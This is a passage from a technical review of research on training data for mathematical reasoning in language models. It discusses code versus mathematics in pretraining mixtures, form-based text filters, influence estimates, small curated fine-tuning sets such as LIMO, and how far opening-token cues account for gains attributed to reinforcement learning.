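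Zhao and colleagues also removed the mathematics domain from the training data. Mathematics scores collapsed, and programming results were mixed. The model trained with mathematics did 37.11% better on Codeforces programming contest problems but 17.30% worse on CruxEval, which tests the ability to predict a short program's output or infer its input. They suggest that mathematics helps with inventing algorithms but competes with tasks that need a mixture of skills.

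### Four more models

The appendix reports the same experiment on two smaller mixtures of experts and two dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the models trained with code, then by those trained without it. The last column averages all the mathematics tests in the appendix table, eight for the mixtures of experts and seven for the dense models.

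| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 9.9 / 13.6 | 54.6 / 56.5 | 33.8 / 35.9 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 46.4 / 49.7 | 30.4 / 31.3 |
| Dense, 5 billion | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 18.0 / 14.3 | 64.6 / 63.1 | 42.5 / 43.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 7.4 / 7.0 | 27.0 / 29.6 | 24.1 / 25.4 |

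On MATH-500, all four models scored 3 to 7 points higher without code. Including code lowered the 32-expert model's score by 21% in relative terms, close to the headline figure for MATH.

On OlympiadBench, by contrast, all four models did better with code, even though the headline result on that benchmark is a loss of 47%. This version of OlympiadBench appears, from the scores, to have had 675 problems, so the four models together solved about 70 more of them with code, while on MATH-500 they solved about 100 fewer. Neither difference looks like chance. It is unclear why code would help with one set of competition problems and hurt with another, but these results at least contradict the idea that code does more harm as the mathematics gets harder.

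The average loss from including code is one or two points, or 3% to 6% in relative terms, much less than the headline 14.38%. The headline figures may come from a larger model, which could explain part of the difference. The appendix lists the smaller versions with 32 and 16 experts instead of 64, but its description of the training setup lists the model with 16.

The results for removing mathematics are even less reliable. All four models scored 1 to 5 points higher on CruxEval when the training text included mathematics, although the headline result is a loss of 17%. On Codeforces problems, mathematics helped one model, hurt one and made no difference to the other two.

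The table also contains mistakes. The 32-expert and 16-expert models have identical overall scores for programming, general knowledge, everyday reasoning and professional knowledge, even though their scores on the individual tests differ. Three of these four are the correct averages for the 16-expert model, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong rows. One 32-expert model scores 20.23% on PIQA, where guessing between the two choices would give about 50%. The overall mathematics scores are not duplicated, but mistakes like these make differences of a point or two harder to trust.

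### How much text the models read

The size of the collection gives a misleading impression of how much training the models had. According to the appendix, training ran for 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step, or about 49 million sequences. The paper doesn't state how long a sequence was. At a common length of 4,096 tokens, the total would be

24,000 × 2,048 × 4,096 ≈ 0.2 trillion tokens,

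about 2% of the collection. Even with sequences of 32,768 tokens, it would be only 16%. To read all 10 trillion tokens on this schedule, each sequence would need to be over 200,000 tokens long.

Because both models had the same schedule, the short training run doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it may make code look less useful than it would be to a large developer. If the models were trained on only 2% of the collection, there was plenty of new mathematics to replace the code. A developer who trains on many trillions of tokens can run out of good mathematical text, and would then have to replace code with repeated or worse documents.

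Zhao and colleagues also compare how often each expert in the models processes a given kind of text. Removing code greatly changed which experts handled programming questions, and also changed which handled some of the mathematics. They take this as evidence that the two domains interact. However, when two models are trained separately, differently numbered experts can end up handling the same kind of text. Training a second model on all seven domains with a different random seed would show how much of the change was due to chance.

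### Damaging code on purpose

Another way to find out what a model gets from code is to corrupt one property of the code and see what the model loses. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with fine-tuning data in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. They collected programming tasks and had GPT-4o-mini write 120,000 solutions, spread evenly over ten languages. They then altered the solutions in 13 ways and fine-tuned models from five families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on each version. Including other variations, they ran 3,331 experiments.

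The table shows how some of the changes would alter a line of Python that counts the cookies in several batches of two dozen. The last column gives Waheed and colleagues' classification.

| Change | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| None | `for b in batches: total += 24  # count cookies` | |
| Remove all spaces | `forbinbatches:total+=24#countcookies` | structural |
| Rename variables | `for var_0 in var_1: var_2 += 24  # count cookies` | semantic |
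| Replace keywords with nonsense | `quux b garply batches: total += 24  # count cookies` | semantic |
| Swap comments | `for b in batches: total += 24  # close the file` | semantic |
| Invent a language | `vexo b un batches: total plim 24  # count cookies` | structural |
| Write pseudocode | FOR EACH batch, ADD 24 TO total | structural |
| Draw a flowchart | [Next batch] → {Any left?} → [Add 24 to total] | structural |
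| Write numbered steps | 1. Go through the batches and add 24 to the total for each one. | structural |

The researchers first tested whether undamaged code helped. They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on code, general questions and answers in ordinary language, or an equal mix of both. The mathematics tests were GSM8K, simple arithmetic, the mathematical part of a general knowledge test, and HRM8K, a set of problems in Korean and English. On mathematics and code understanding, one of the two versions trained with code came first in 86% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance when two of the four options contain code. This is reasonable evidence that code helps, although the code and ordinary-language examples also differ in their questions and in who wrote the answers.

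Nearly all the changes made the models worse on average. Structural changes did more damage than semantic ones, particularly in mathematics and programming, and the gap was clearer in larger models. Waheed and colleagues compare this to the finding that shuffling the steps of a reasoning trace does more harm than changing its numbers.

Their result has a similar weakness, because the two groups of changes differ in size as well as type. Five of the eight semantic changes affect only the comments, and one of those five improves them. Four of the five structural changes rewrite the whole solution, and the fifth removes every space, which runs words together as well as destroying the layout. A model might well learn less from a complete rewrite than from a program with a silly comment, even if structure is not what matters.

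The pseudocode results cast further doubt on the grouping. On tasks other than writing programs, pseudocode and flowcharts often did as well as the original code and sometimes better, although both count as structural damage. The harm in that group must therefore come mostly from the other three changes. Numbered steps in ordinary language generally did worst, even though they describe the same algorithm.

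Pseudocode can therefore replace code for mathematics, at least in fine-tuning models of this size. It also uses fewer tokens, because the researchers kept the number of examples the same and pseudocode is much shorter. This suggests that models probably don't need exact syntax or programs that run. Like code, pseudocode and flowcharts use a compact notation that marks each loop, condition and result. The numbered steps put the same information into sentences, where it is harder to pick out. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all of these versions, and it may have left out more detail in some than in others.

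Solutions with nonsense keywords or absurd comments would confuse a person, but for models they often worked about as well as solutions with milder changes. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the models rely on regular patterns that remain in the altered code. A program with consistently renamed keywords still has the same variables, numbers and order of operations, so it keeps much of its reasoning.

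Models fine-tuned on Python, JavaScript, PHP or TypeScript did worse at mathematics than those fine-tuned on languages such as Java and Rust, which make the programmer spell out more details. The researchers describe the overall differences between groups of languages as small, and each language had only about 12,000 examples.

### Code compared with what

Both studies provide evidence that a model can benefit from code-like organisation without training on working programs. Waheed and colleagues used pseudocode, and Zhao and colleagues ran a separate experiment with mathematical text that a classifier had selected for its resemblance to code.

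The studies disagree about whether code itself helps with mathematics. The stage of training may explain some of the disagreement, since a few thousand steps of fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model already has, while pretraining has to create them. The studies also compared code with different alternatives. Waheed and colleagues compared it with general questions and answers, and Petty and colleagues compared it with ordinary web text. Code did better in both cases, at least up to a point. Zhao and colleagues replaced code with data that was partly mathematics, and code mostly did worse. All three results make sense if code prepares a model for mathematics better than everyday prose does, but not as well as mathematics itself.

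This does not explain everything. All four additional models that Zhao and colleagues trained also scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher without code on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. In contrast, Aryabumi and colleagues found that a mixture with 25% code improved reasoning in ordinary language by 3.4% over text alone. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues' models without code were still trained on notebooks, tutorials and question-and-answer pages containing code, while Aryabumi and colleagues had removed GitHub and Stack Exchange from their text. If most of the benefit comes from text mixed with code, adding standalone programs would contribute little.

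Zhao and colleagues favour that explanation, but they did not test it directly, because they trained every model on the mixed domain. Removing that domain, with and without the standalone programs, would show which of the two helped.

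## Selecting mathematical text by its form

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether mathematical text that resembles code is better training material than other mathematical text. If it is, a developer could cheaply improve a model's mathematical ability by selecting training text with software that recognises notation and layout but does not interpret the mathematics.

### A code detector for mathematics

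The experiment used the same collection as the one on removing programs, and it had four stages:

1. The researchers gathered 200,000 pieces of program code without mathematical content and 200,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. They trained FastText, a simple text classifier, to tell the two apart.
3. The classifier scored the documents in the mathematics domain. The researchers called the ones above a certain score cognitive scaffolds.
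4. They trained a model on a collection in which these scaffold samples replaced some of the other mathematics. The total amount of mathematics stayed the same.

FastText is free software that researchers at Facebook released in 2016, and it is fast enough to sort billions of web pages. Like other word-based classifiers, it in effect averages one weight per item, which can be a word, a word fragment or a short phrase:

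f(x) = σ((w₁ + w₂ + … + w_m) / m).

Here x is a document with m items, and wᵢ is the weight of the i-th item, which is higher if the item is more typical of code. The function σ converts the average into a number between 0 and 1. The selection rule is

D_cog = { x ∈ D_math : f(x) ≥ τ },

where D_math is the set of mathematical documents and τ is the threshold. Zhao and colleagues describe typical scaffold samples as containing subgoals, derivations or checks, but none of these is part of the rule.

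| Test | Relative change with scaffold samples |
|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | +47.78% |
| College Math | +30.05% |
| MATH | +23.17% |
| MathBench | +14.51% |
| CMath (Chinese elementary-school problems) | −2.00% |
| GSM8K | −6.29% |
| Mathematics, average | +17.56% |

Scores on programming tests fell by about 1%. These are all relative changes. The four smaller models from the code experiments solved 23% to 38% of MATH-500, so a 23% gain would be about 5 to 9 percentage points. Similarly, the loss would be 2 to 4 points on GSM8K and 1 or 2 points on CMath. The gain on MATH is probably too large to be chance, but the losses on the easier tests may be small enough to be.

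Zhao and colleagues suggest that structured text can hinder a model on easy problems, which it could solve directly in ordinary language. In their conference abstract, they describe this contrast as one between formal and natural-language reasoning. This is a slightly different claim, since a text can be formal without being well organised.

### What the classifier learned

On a separate set of 188,678 texts, the classifier was right 97% of the time, and 99.98% of the texts it labelled as code were code. These figures do not measure how well it recognises reasoning, because every text in the set was either code or ordinary prose. The set also seems to have been mostly code. The classifier missed 3.35% of the code and made almost no mistakes on prose, so its overall error rate of 3.04% is possible only if about 90% of the texts were code. A classifier that always answered "code" would then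 have been right about 90% of the time.

The choice of prose made the classifier's task even easier. The researchers had removed web texts with many code symbols, such as the equals sign, and texts with programming keywords, Markdown formatting or several indented lines. Almost any page of algebra has more equals signs than the remaining prose, so the classifier scores it as more like code. The score may largely measure how dense the notation is. The scaffold samples did have about 40% more symbols for their length than the reference texts.

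More than half of the selected text was indented, compared with almost none of the reference text, and this difference is harder to explain. Standard FastText ignores the amount of space between words. Unless the researchers marked indentation in some other way, the classifier could not detect it directly and must have selected for another feature that often occurs in indented text.

Zhao and colleagues also used code and prose to set the threshold, to let in as little ordinary text as possible. They then checked a sample of the selected documents for leftover code. Neither step tested whether the selected documents contained better reasoning than the rejected ones.

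### Other explanations for the gain

The results are reasonable evidence that the text this filter selects is better training material than the mathematical text it replaced. They are much weaker evidence that the selected text is better because of its structure, since filtering for one property also selects for others that tend to accompany it.

The scaffold samples were much longer than the reference texts, with an average length of 2,821 compared with 531, in a unit that the paper does not define. If the replaced documents were as short as the reference texts, training on scaffold samples would cover about a fifth as many documents for the same number of tokens, but each would be more likely to contain a complete solution to a hard problem. It is unclear how short the replaced documents were, though, because the paper labels the reference texts "MATH", which is also the name of the benchmark,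 and an average of 531 would be surprisingly short for a collection that includes research papers.

The source of the text could also explain the gain. Zhao and colleagues' mathematical data includes synthetic text that they generated to cover core concepts and patterns of proof. Their sample solution to the divisibility problem, with its numbered headings, indented lines and closing check, looks more like the output of a language model than a typical web page. If the filter favoured synthetic documents, which would also explain the indentation, the gain may have come from the ability of the model that wrote them.

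The filter may also have changed the subject matter of the training data. Dense notation is more common in competition algebra and university mathematics than in word problems, and the tests that improved are closer to competition and university mathematics. GSM8K and CMath consist mostly of word problems, so if scaffold samples replaced prose about such problems, scores on these tests could fall even without a conflict between structured reasoning and ordinary language.

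Zhao and colleagues report none of the following comparisons, each of which would address one of these explanations:

| Text that replaces other mathematics | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Documents as long as the scaffold samples, chosen without regard to form | Length |
| Scaffold samples from human-written sources only | Synthetic text |
| Other documents on the same subjects and at the same level | Content |
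| A random selection, as small as the set of scaffold samples | Repetition of a smaller set, or chance |
| The scaffold samples themselves, rewritten as plain paragraphs | Everything except form |

The last comparison would be the most informative, because both models would be trained on the same mathematics. The researchers also did not systematically vary the proportion of scaffold samples, and they note that a higher proportion might not be better.

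Zhao and colleagues also compared how models trained with and without the scaffold samples distribute tokens among their experts. The samples made little difference, which they take as a sign that such text improves reasoning without disturbing other abilities. But one would expect a small difference anyway, because the change replaced some mathematical text with other mathematical text instead of removing a whole domain.

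The cause of the gain matters a great deal to developers who plan to add numbering and indentation to text that lacks them, but it may not matter to those who only want to choose among existing documents.

### Filters for reasoning and level

Developers more often select mathematical text by asking a language model to judge its content. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, describe how they built the FineMath collection of web pages. They had found that existing collections contained too little step-by-step reasoning and too many advanced academic papers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct therefore rated a sample of pages from 1 to 5:

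| Points | What the page has to offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some mathematical content |
| 2 | A mathematical topic, even if the page is badly written or too advanced |
| 3 | Reasoning or problem solving, even without step-by-step explanations |
| 4 | Clear deductions and step-by-step solutions, at a level no higher than early university |
| 5 | Outstanding value for teaching at school, with detailed and easy explanations |

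A smaller classifier learned to predict these ratings and then rated the remaining pages. The strictest version of FineMath keeps only pages rated 4 or 5, which total 10 billion tokens.

To compare collections, the researchers took a 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens, and trained each copy further on 60 billion tokens from one collection and 40 billion tokens of the model's usual training text. The copy trained on the strictest version of FineMath scored about twice as high on GSM8K and six times as high on MATH as the copy trained on InfiMM-WebMath, an earlier collection. These two collections differ in their sources as well as their filters, so a cleaner comparison is between InfiMM-WebMath and a version of it filtered with the FineMath classifier, which kept 8.5 billion of its 40 billion tokens. The filtered version also beat the original, though the gains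 stopped after about ten passes through it.

Selection within a single source therefore works, but a page gets the fourth point only if it has both step-by-step solutions and a suitable level. GSM8K and MATH are school-level tests, so filtering by level alone might have given much of the same benefit.

The examples used to train a filter can matter more than the software. DCLM, a general web collection, also used FastText, but its positive examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. In Ben Allal and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on DCLM did better on everyday reasoning, while one trained on pages rated highly for educational value did better on school and university subjects.

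Later collections have reused the FineMath classifier. The highest-rated part of *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) is 5.5 times as large as its FineMath counterpart, and training on it gives substantially better results in mathematics, code and general knowledge. Since both used the same classifier, the improvement must come from something else, such as the amount of text or how well it was extracted from web pages. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that renders each page in a text-only browser and has a language model convert the formulas to a uniform notation before the FineMath classifier rates the result.

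Another approach is to select pages and then reorganise them. *daVinci-LLM* also describes MegaMath-Web-Pro, a dataset made from pages with high FineMath ratings. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote these pages to remove noise and put the content in a logical order, while keeping the original length. Comparing models trained on the pages before and after rewriting would come close to the missing experiment on form. However, the rewriting model might also correct mistakes or fill in missing steps, so the comparison would not completely isolate the effect of organisation.

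*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports gains of 3 to 10 percentage points on every mathematics benchmark used, after the developers rewrote about a tenth of their mathematical web text in new styles, such as a teacher guiding a student. Zhao and colleagues prioritized precision when selecting text, but the AliceAI developers abandoned a fast, high-precision classifier because it discarded too many useful documents.

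Researchers rarely test properties of web text one at a time. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) trained models on 42.8 billion tokens of text selected for a single property, such as deep reasoning, practical procedures or an educational level above the lowest. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to GSM8K, Minerva Math and other tests. Filters for reasoning depth and for procedures generally did better than no filter, but the timeliness filter, which kept only text that does not go out of date, did best.

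Filtering pages by how long they stay current improves a model's mathematics indirectly, by removing news, which contains little reasoning, and keeping textbooks and tutorials. Among pages that never go out of date, 32% contained intermediate or advanced reasoning, compared with 6% of the most time-sensitive pages. A classifier for code-like layout could also improve mathematics indirectly, by selecting pages that contain more reasoning.

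### From answers back to documents

Influence studies start from a model's answer and estimate which training documents made it more likely. A common formula for the influence of a document x is

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the answer and L for the loss on x. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which accounts for how strongly the rest of the training text holds each parameter in place. The formula approximates how fast f would rise if x counted slightly more in training. This avoids having to retrain the model for every document, although researchers can only approximate H for a large model.

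Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pieces of pretraining text by their influence on 40 factual answers and 40 worked solutions to simple math problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential pieces contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but to almost none of the mathematical ones.

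Influential documents for mathematics questions often showed how to carry out the procedure. For every slope question, the 100 most influential pieces for the larger model included a formula or a program for calculating slopes. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to the others, which had different numbers. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to the shared procedure and some of it to the format of the steps.

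Stack Exchange pages appeared among the most influential documents about ten times as often as expected from their share of the text, and other code about twice as often. But code was similarly over-represented among the documents that made correct answers less likely, so its concentration near the top of the ranking does not prove that adding code would help overall. Ruis and colleagues also examined only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining text, and they acknowledge that the most influential documents may have been elsewhere.

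Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied the same kind of estimate to fine-tuning data, down to single tokens. In long mathematical traces, the most influential tokens were often logical connectives such as "therefore", "however" and "wait". In programming traces, they were more often headings and pieces of syntax. If these estimates are right, code-like form is a questionable guide for selecting mathematical traces. But the estimates are hard to reconcile with the finding that removing words like "wait" from training traces did fairly little damage.

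*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested influence estimates by retraining. The researchers trained small models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic in four formats. Three formats presented the same kind of two-step calculation, such as multiplying 17 by 2 and adding 6, as labelled steps, ordinary sentences or lines of code. The fourth consisted of isolated facts like 88 × 2 = 176. The 200 test problems put the addition before the multiplication. The researchers took a model with 152 million parameters that had just begun to solve these problems and continued training it after deleting equal amounts of text in one format or another.

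| Deleted text | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Ordinary sentences | 144 |
| Lines of code | 139 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Labelled steps | 0 |

The test problems use the same labels as the training examples, which weakens this otherwise strong evidence for labelled steps. A model trained without those examples may be able to do the arithmetic but fail to write its answer in the expected form. A second test in ordinary sentences would show how much of the effect comes from the match between training and test.

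Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual pieces of text hardly agreed between training runs, even on identical text, with correlations below 0.09. The overall pattern for each format was much more stable, so influence studies may be a better guide to types of text than to particular documents. Even then, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

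### Choosing solutions for fine-tuning

Form matters more in selecting fine-tuning data, because developers can generate several solutions to each problem and keep the one they prefer. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 817 examples. They started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They then chose correct, clearly organised solutions with very frequent checks and explanations that build up gradually.

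| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| NuminaMath, random selection | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| Past AIME problems with R1 solutions | 500 | 51.5 | 91.2 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity, but their main comparisons, with NuminaMath and OpenThoughts, cannot establish this. NuminaMath contains short solutions, which also harmed the same student model in the experiments with damaged traces. OpenThoughts contains DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. Training on OpenThoughts gave an oddly low score on MATH-500, given that 500 DeepSeek-R1 solutions raised the score to 91.2%, so the training settings may not have suited this dataset.

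The fourth row of the table is more informative because its 500 problems were chosen at random from past AIME exams, and R1 wrote the solutions, apparently without any selection for form. Training on them gave most of the improvement that LIMO did, with fewer examples. The remaining difference of 4 to 6 points could come from LIMO's choice of solutions, its wider range of problems or its larger size. A fair test of LIMO's criteria for solutions would compare training on its solutions with training on randomly chosen correct solutions to the same 817 problems.

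Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to one set of 500 problems into five quality levels, based on organisation, explanation and checking. The model trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH-500 than the one trained on the worst. Problem difficulty can't explain the gap, because every level used the same problems. But solutions at the lowest level were mostly bare lists of steps, and training on better levels led to longer responses, so length and checking could explain the gap as easily as organisation. The mix of human-written and model-written solutions also differed between levels.

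A revised version of LIMO made the selection of solutions more mechanical. According to *LIMO LessisMoreforReasoning*, an online summary, each trace gets a score with four parts:

- 30% for longer, more fully explained reasoning
- 20% for words that signal checking, such as "verify"
- 25% for tentative words, such as "perhaps"
- 25% for connectives, such as "therefore"

The word counts are relative to the length of the text. Like the code detector, this score measures form almost exclusively, but it rewards very different features. A page of indented equations would score almost nothing for connectives, while a rambling trace with the right vocabulary could score well.

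Another small dataset from early 2025, s1, has 1,000 examples. According to Kou and colleagues, its developers chose them from 59,000 candidates for good formatting, long reasoning traces and variety of subject. Because the examples were also chosen for length, good results from training on all 1,000 do not show that formatting contributed.

Difficulty has been easier to vary separately. Ye and colleagues had R1 solve 500 easy MATH problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME exams. With the same teacher and number of problems, training on the AIME problems gave an AIME score 16 points higher than training on easier ones. The gain may not come from difficulty alone, because harder problems also lead to longer solutions and past AIME problems resemble the AIME test. But the model trained on AIME problems also did best of the three on MATH-500, where it didn't have the advantage of training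 on problems resembling the test.

Kou and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems in a set of 17,000 R1 traces in mathematics and programming. In one version, they replaced easy mathematics problems with harder ones from OpenThoughts, which has the same teacher and sources, and replaced hard programming tasks with easier ones. In another version, they made the mathematics easier and the programming harder.

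| Model and training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original set | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original set | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 |

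The paper emphasises that harder mathematics doubled the smaller model's score on AIME 2024, but that is a gain of only three problems. Easier mathematics did not lower any AIME score compared with the original set. The differences on MATH-500 are small, though the ranking is consistent with a modest benefit from harder mathematics.

### Whether to keep the detours

Developers can also keep a long trace but cut parts of it. Kou and colleagues tested whether models benefit from traces that look for another method after reaching a correct answer, which researchers often dismiss as overthinking. They had GPT-4o cut these passages from the 17,000 traces. This lowered the trained model's score on MATH-500 from 77.2% to 73.8% and its score on a programming test from 33.8% to 32.0%. The cuts also left fewer tokens to train on, so the second methods may have helped just by providing more mathematics.

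*LIMOPro* (2025) argues for careful pruning instead. It distinguishes the steps that lead to the answer from supporting ones, such as checks, corrections and alternative methods. It estimates the importance of each supporting step from how well a model can predict the answer, then removes the least important ones. The two approaches are compatible, because some detours could be useful training material even if many are not. However, the pruning rule could remove useful steps, because a failed attempt may teach a student how to recover from a mistake without making the answer easier to predict.

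### Traces that suit the student

The same solutions can help one model but not another. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, on the LIMO examples, and it scored only 10.0% on AIME. When Red Hat (2025) trained smaller models on the examples, Phi-4 improved significantly, while Llama and Granite hardly improved. A criterion based only on the text cannot predict such differences.

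Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, therefore build traces around the student model. They define the usefulness of a set of traces as

U = M(student trained with the traces) − M(student trained on the same examples without them),

where M is the score on a chosen test. Under this definition, a trace can be useful for one student and useless for another, however well organised it is.

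Their method, ReDiST, works as follows:

1. The student makes four attempts at each question.
2. An untrained copy of the student reads the question, the source text and each attempt. The method keeps the attempt that makes the correct answer most probable, preferring attempts that reached it.
3. A second model revises this attempt. If the student's answer was wrong, the second model also sees the correct answer and repairs the reasoning.
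4. The untrained copy reads the revised versions too, and the method chooses one from which the copy can recover the answer.
5. The student trains on the chosen traces, with some additional weight on the final answers.

The questions in these experiments require combining facts from several passages and do not involve mathematics. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on questions from the MuSiQue collection and also tested it on questions from 2Wiki.

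| Training traces | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Student's own traces, selected by the untrained copy | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| New traces by the second model, without the student's attempt | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| Full method | 58.4 | 68.6 |

Selection by the untrained copy helped a great deal even before any rewriting. The second model's traces worked worse on 2Wiki than the student's selected attempts, although it had access to the same source text and answers. This suggests that starting from the student's own reasoning can matter more than a cleaner presentation. The full method also beat three other ways of selecting traces for their fit with the student. It beat the closest competing rewriting method by 5.3 points on 2Wiki but by only half a point on MuSiQue, a difference that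 could easily be chance with 1,000 questions.

It is uncertain whether this would work for mathematics. The copy of the student could favour a trace just because it states the answer, as happened when other models had to answer AIME problems immediately from a borrowed trace. Question answering mostly requires finding the right facts, which the student can check against the source text. A mathematical trace has to supply the intermediate results itself, so a trace that makes the answer easy to guess could still leave out the steps the student most needs to learn.

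## Whether the model learns a skill or a cue, and how far the gains carry

A model that scores higher after training on organised text may have learned a new procedure. Or it may already have had the procedure but seldom used it, and the text only made it more likely to begin a solution in the right way. Several earlier results suggest this second explanation, which researchers call elicitation. For instance, models improved after training on fewer than a thousand examples, and training on only incorrect solutions prepared Llama for reinforcement learning on Countdown as well as training on correct ones did.

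Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) show in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* how much the beginning of an answer can matter. They sampled 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems from Olmo-3-7B before any fine-tuning and sorted them by their opening. Most answers began with a full stop that completed the prompt's last sentence.

| Opening | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
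| Full stop, then a paragraph break | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop, then a single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |
| All answers | 100% | 41.5% |

For a problem x, the chance of a correct answer is a sum over the possible openings c:

P(correct | x) = Σ p(c | x) · P(correct | x, c).

Elicitation changes how often the model begins in each way, p(c | x), while a new skill raises how often a given beginning leads to the right answer, P(correct | x, c). If Olmo always used the paragraph break and every success rate in the table stayed the same, its score would rise from 42% to 72% without the model learning any new mathematics.

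The two explanations lead to different predictions. Elicitation should need very little training text, while a new procedure will usually need more, unless it is a simple one. They also differ about repeated sampling. A model that solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. If training only elicits a skill the model already has, the original model should therefore solve most of the same problems when it gets several attempts. If training adds a skill, some problems should remain unsolved however many attempts the original model gets. Elicitation should also help in subjects the training text never mentions, wherever the model has abilities it is not using, while a new procedure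 should help only with problems that call for it.

### Two opening tokens

Wang and colleagues tested elicitation without changing the model's parameters. They wrote the first two tokens of every answer and let the model continue. To choose these tokens, they took the 20 openings the model was most likely to use and sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems with each opening. They picked the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often, so they did not need the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, this opening was a full stop with a paragraph break, followed by "Okay".

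The table compares this cue with direct reinforcement learning on the same model. In the last three columns, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test | No cue | Cue | After reinforcement learning | No cue, 16 attempts | Cue, 16 attempts | After reinforcement learning, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
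| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 93.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 67.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 68.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 57.1 |

On GSM8K and MATH-500, a two-token cue raised scores at least as much as reinforcement learning did, and the original model could already solve nearly every problem within 16 attempts. These gains are therefore well explained as elicitation of skills the model already had. Elicitation explains less of the gain on the four harder tests, where the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 5 to 12 points higher than the original model given the cue. With 16 attempts per problem on AIME, the trained model scored about 16 points higher than the original model in both years. The margins of error are wide with 30 problems, but reinforcement learning seems to have taught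 the model more than a better way to begin its answers.

But 16 failed attempts do not prove that a model lacks a skill. With 16 attempts at each problem, another base model, SmolLM3-3B, solved 55% of GSM8K without a cue and 96% with a cue. The cue did not change the model itself, so it must already have been able to solve many of the problems it had failed 16 times.

Reinforcement learning seems to work largely by finding the same cue. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, it raised the probability of the two opening tokens from 14% to 65%. After those tokens, the trained and original models made similar predictions when given the same text. The original model scored 77.7% when it continued from openings written by the trained model, but the trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued from the original model's openings.

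### Length and style

The cue also made answers longer, with the average rising from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Wang and colleagues checked in several ways whether length alone could explain the gain:

- Some other openings led to answers twice as long as the cued ones, yet scored lower than no cue at all.
- Ten random openings all made answers longer, but none scored above 47%.
- When the researchers cut every answer off at the same number of tokens, the cue did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.
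- Without the cue, taking the most common of several answers matched a single cued answer only with nine samples, which used 6.7 times as many tokens.

These controls are convincing for this model. Extra tokens helped only when the model used them in a certain way, and the openings led to very different writing. After "Okay", 97% of answers contained phrases that signal checking. After "To", the model wrote ordinary textbook solutions. Only 5% of these contained such phrases, and 57% were correct. After "Problem", only 6% of answers were correct. One of those answers restated the task under a heading, gave a rationale and listed the steps, but never did the calculation. Olmo had evidently learned several kinds of organised writing, some of which were of little use for solving problems.

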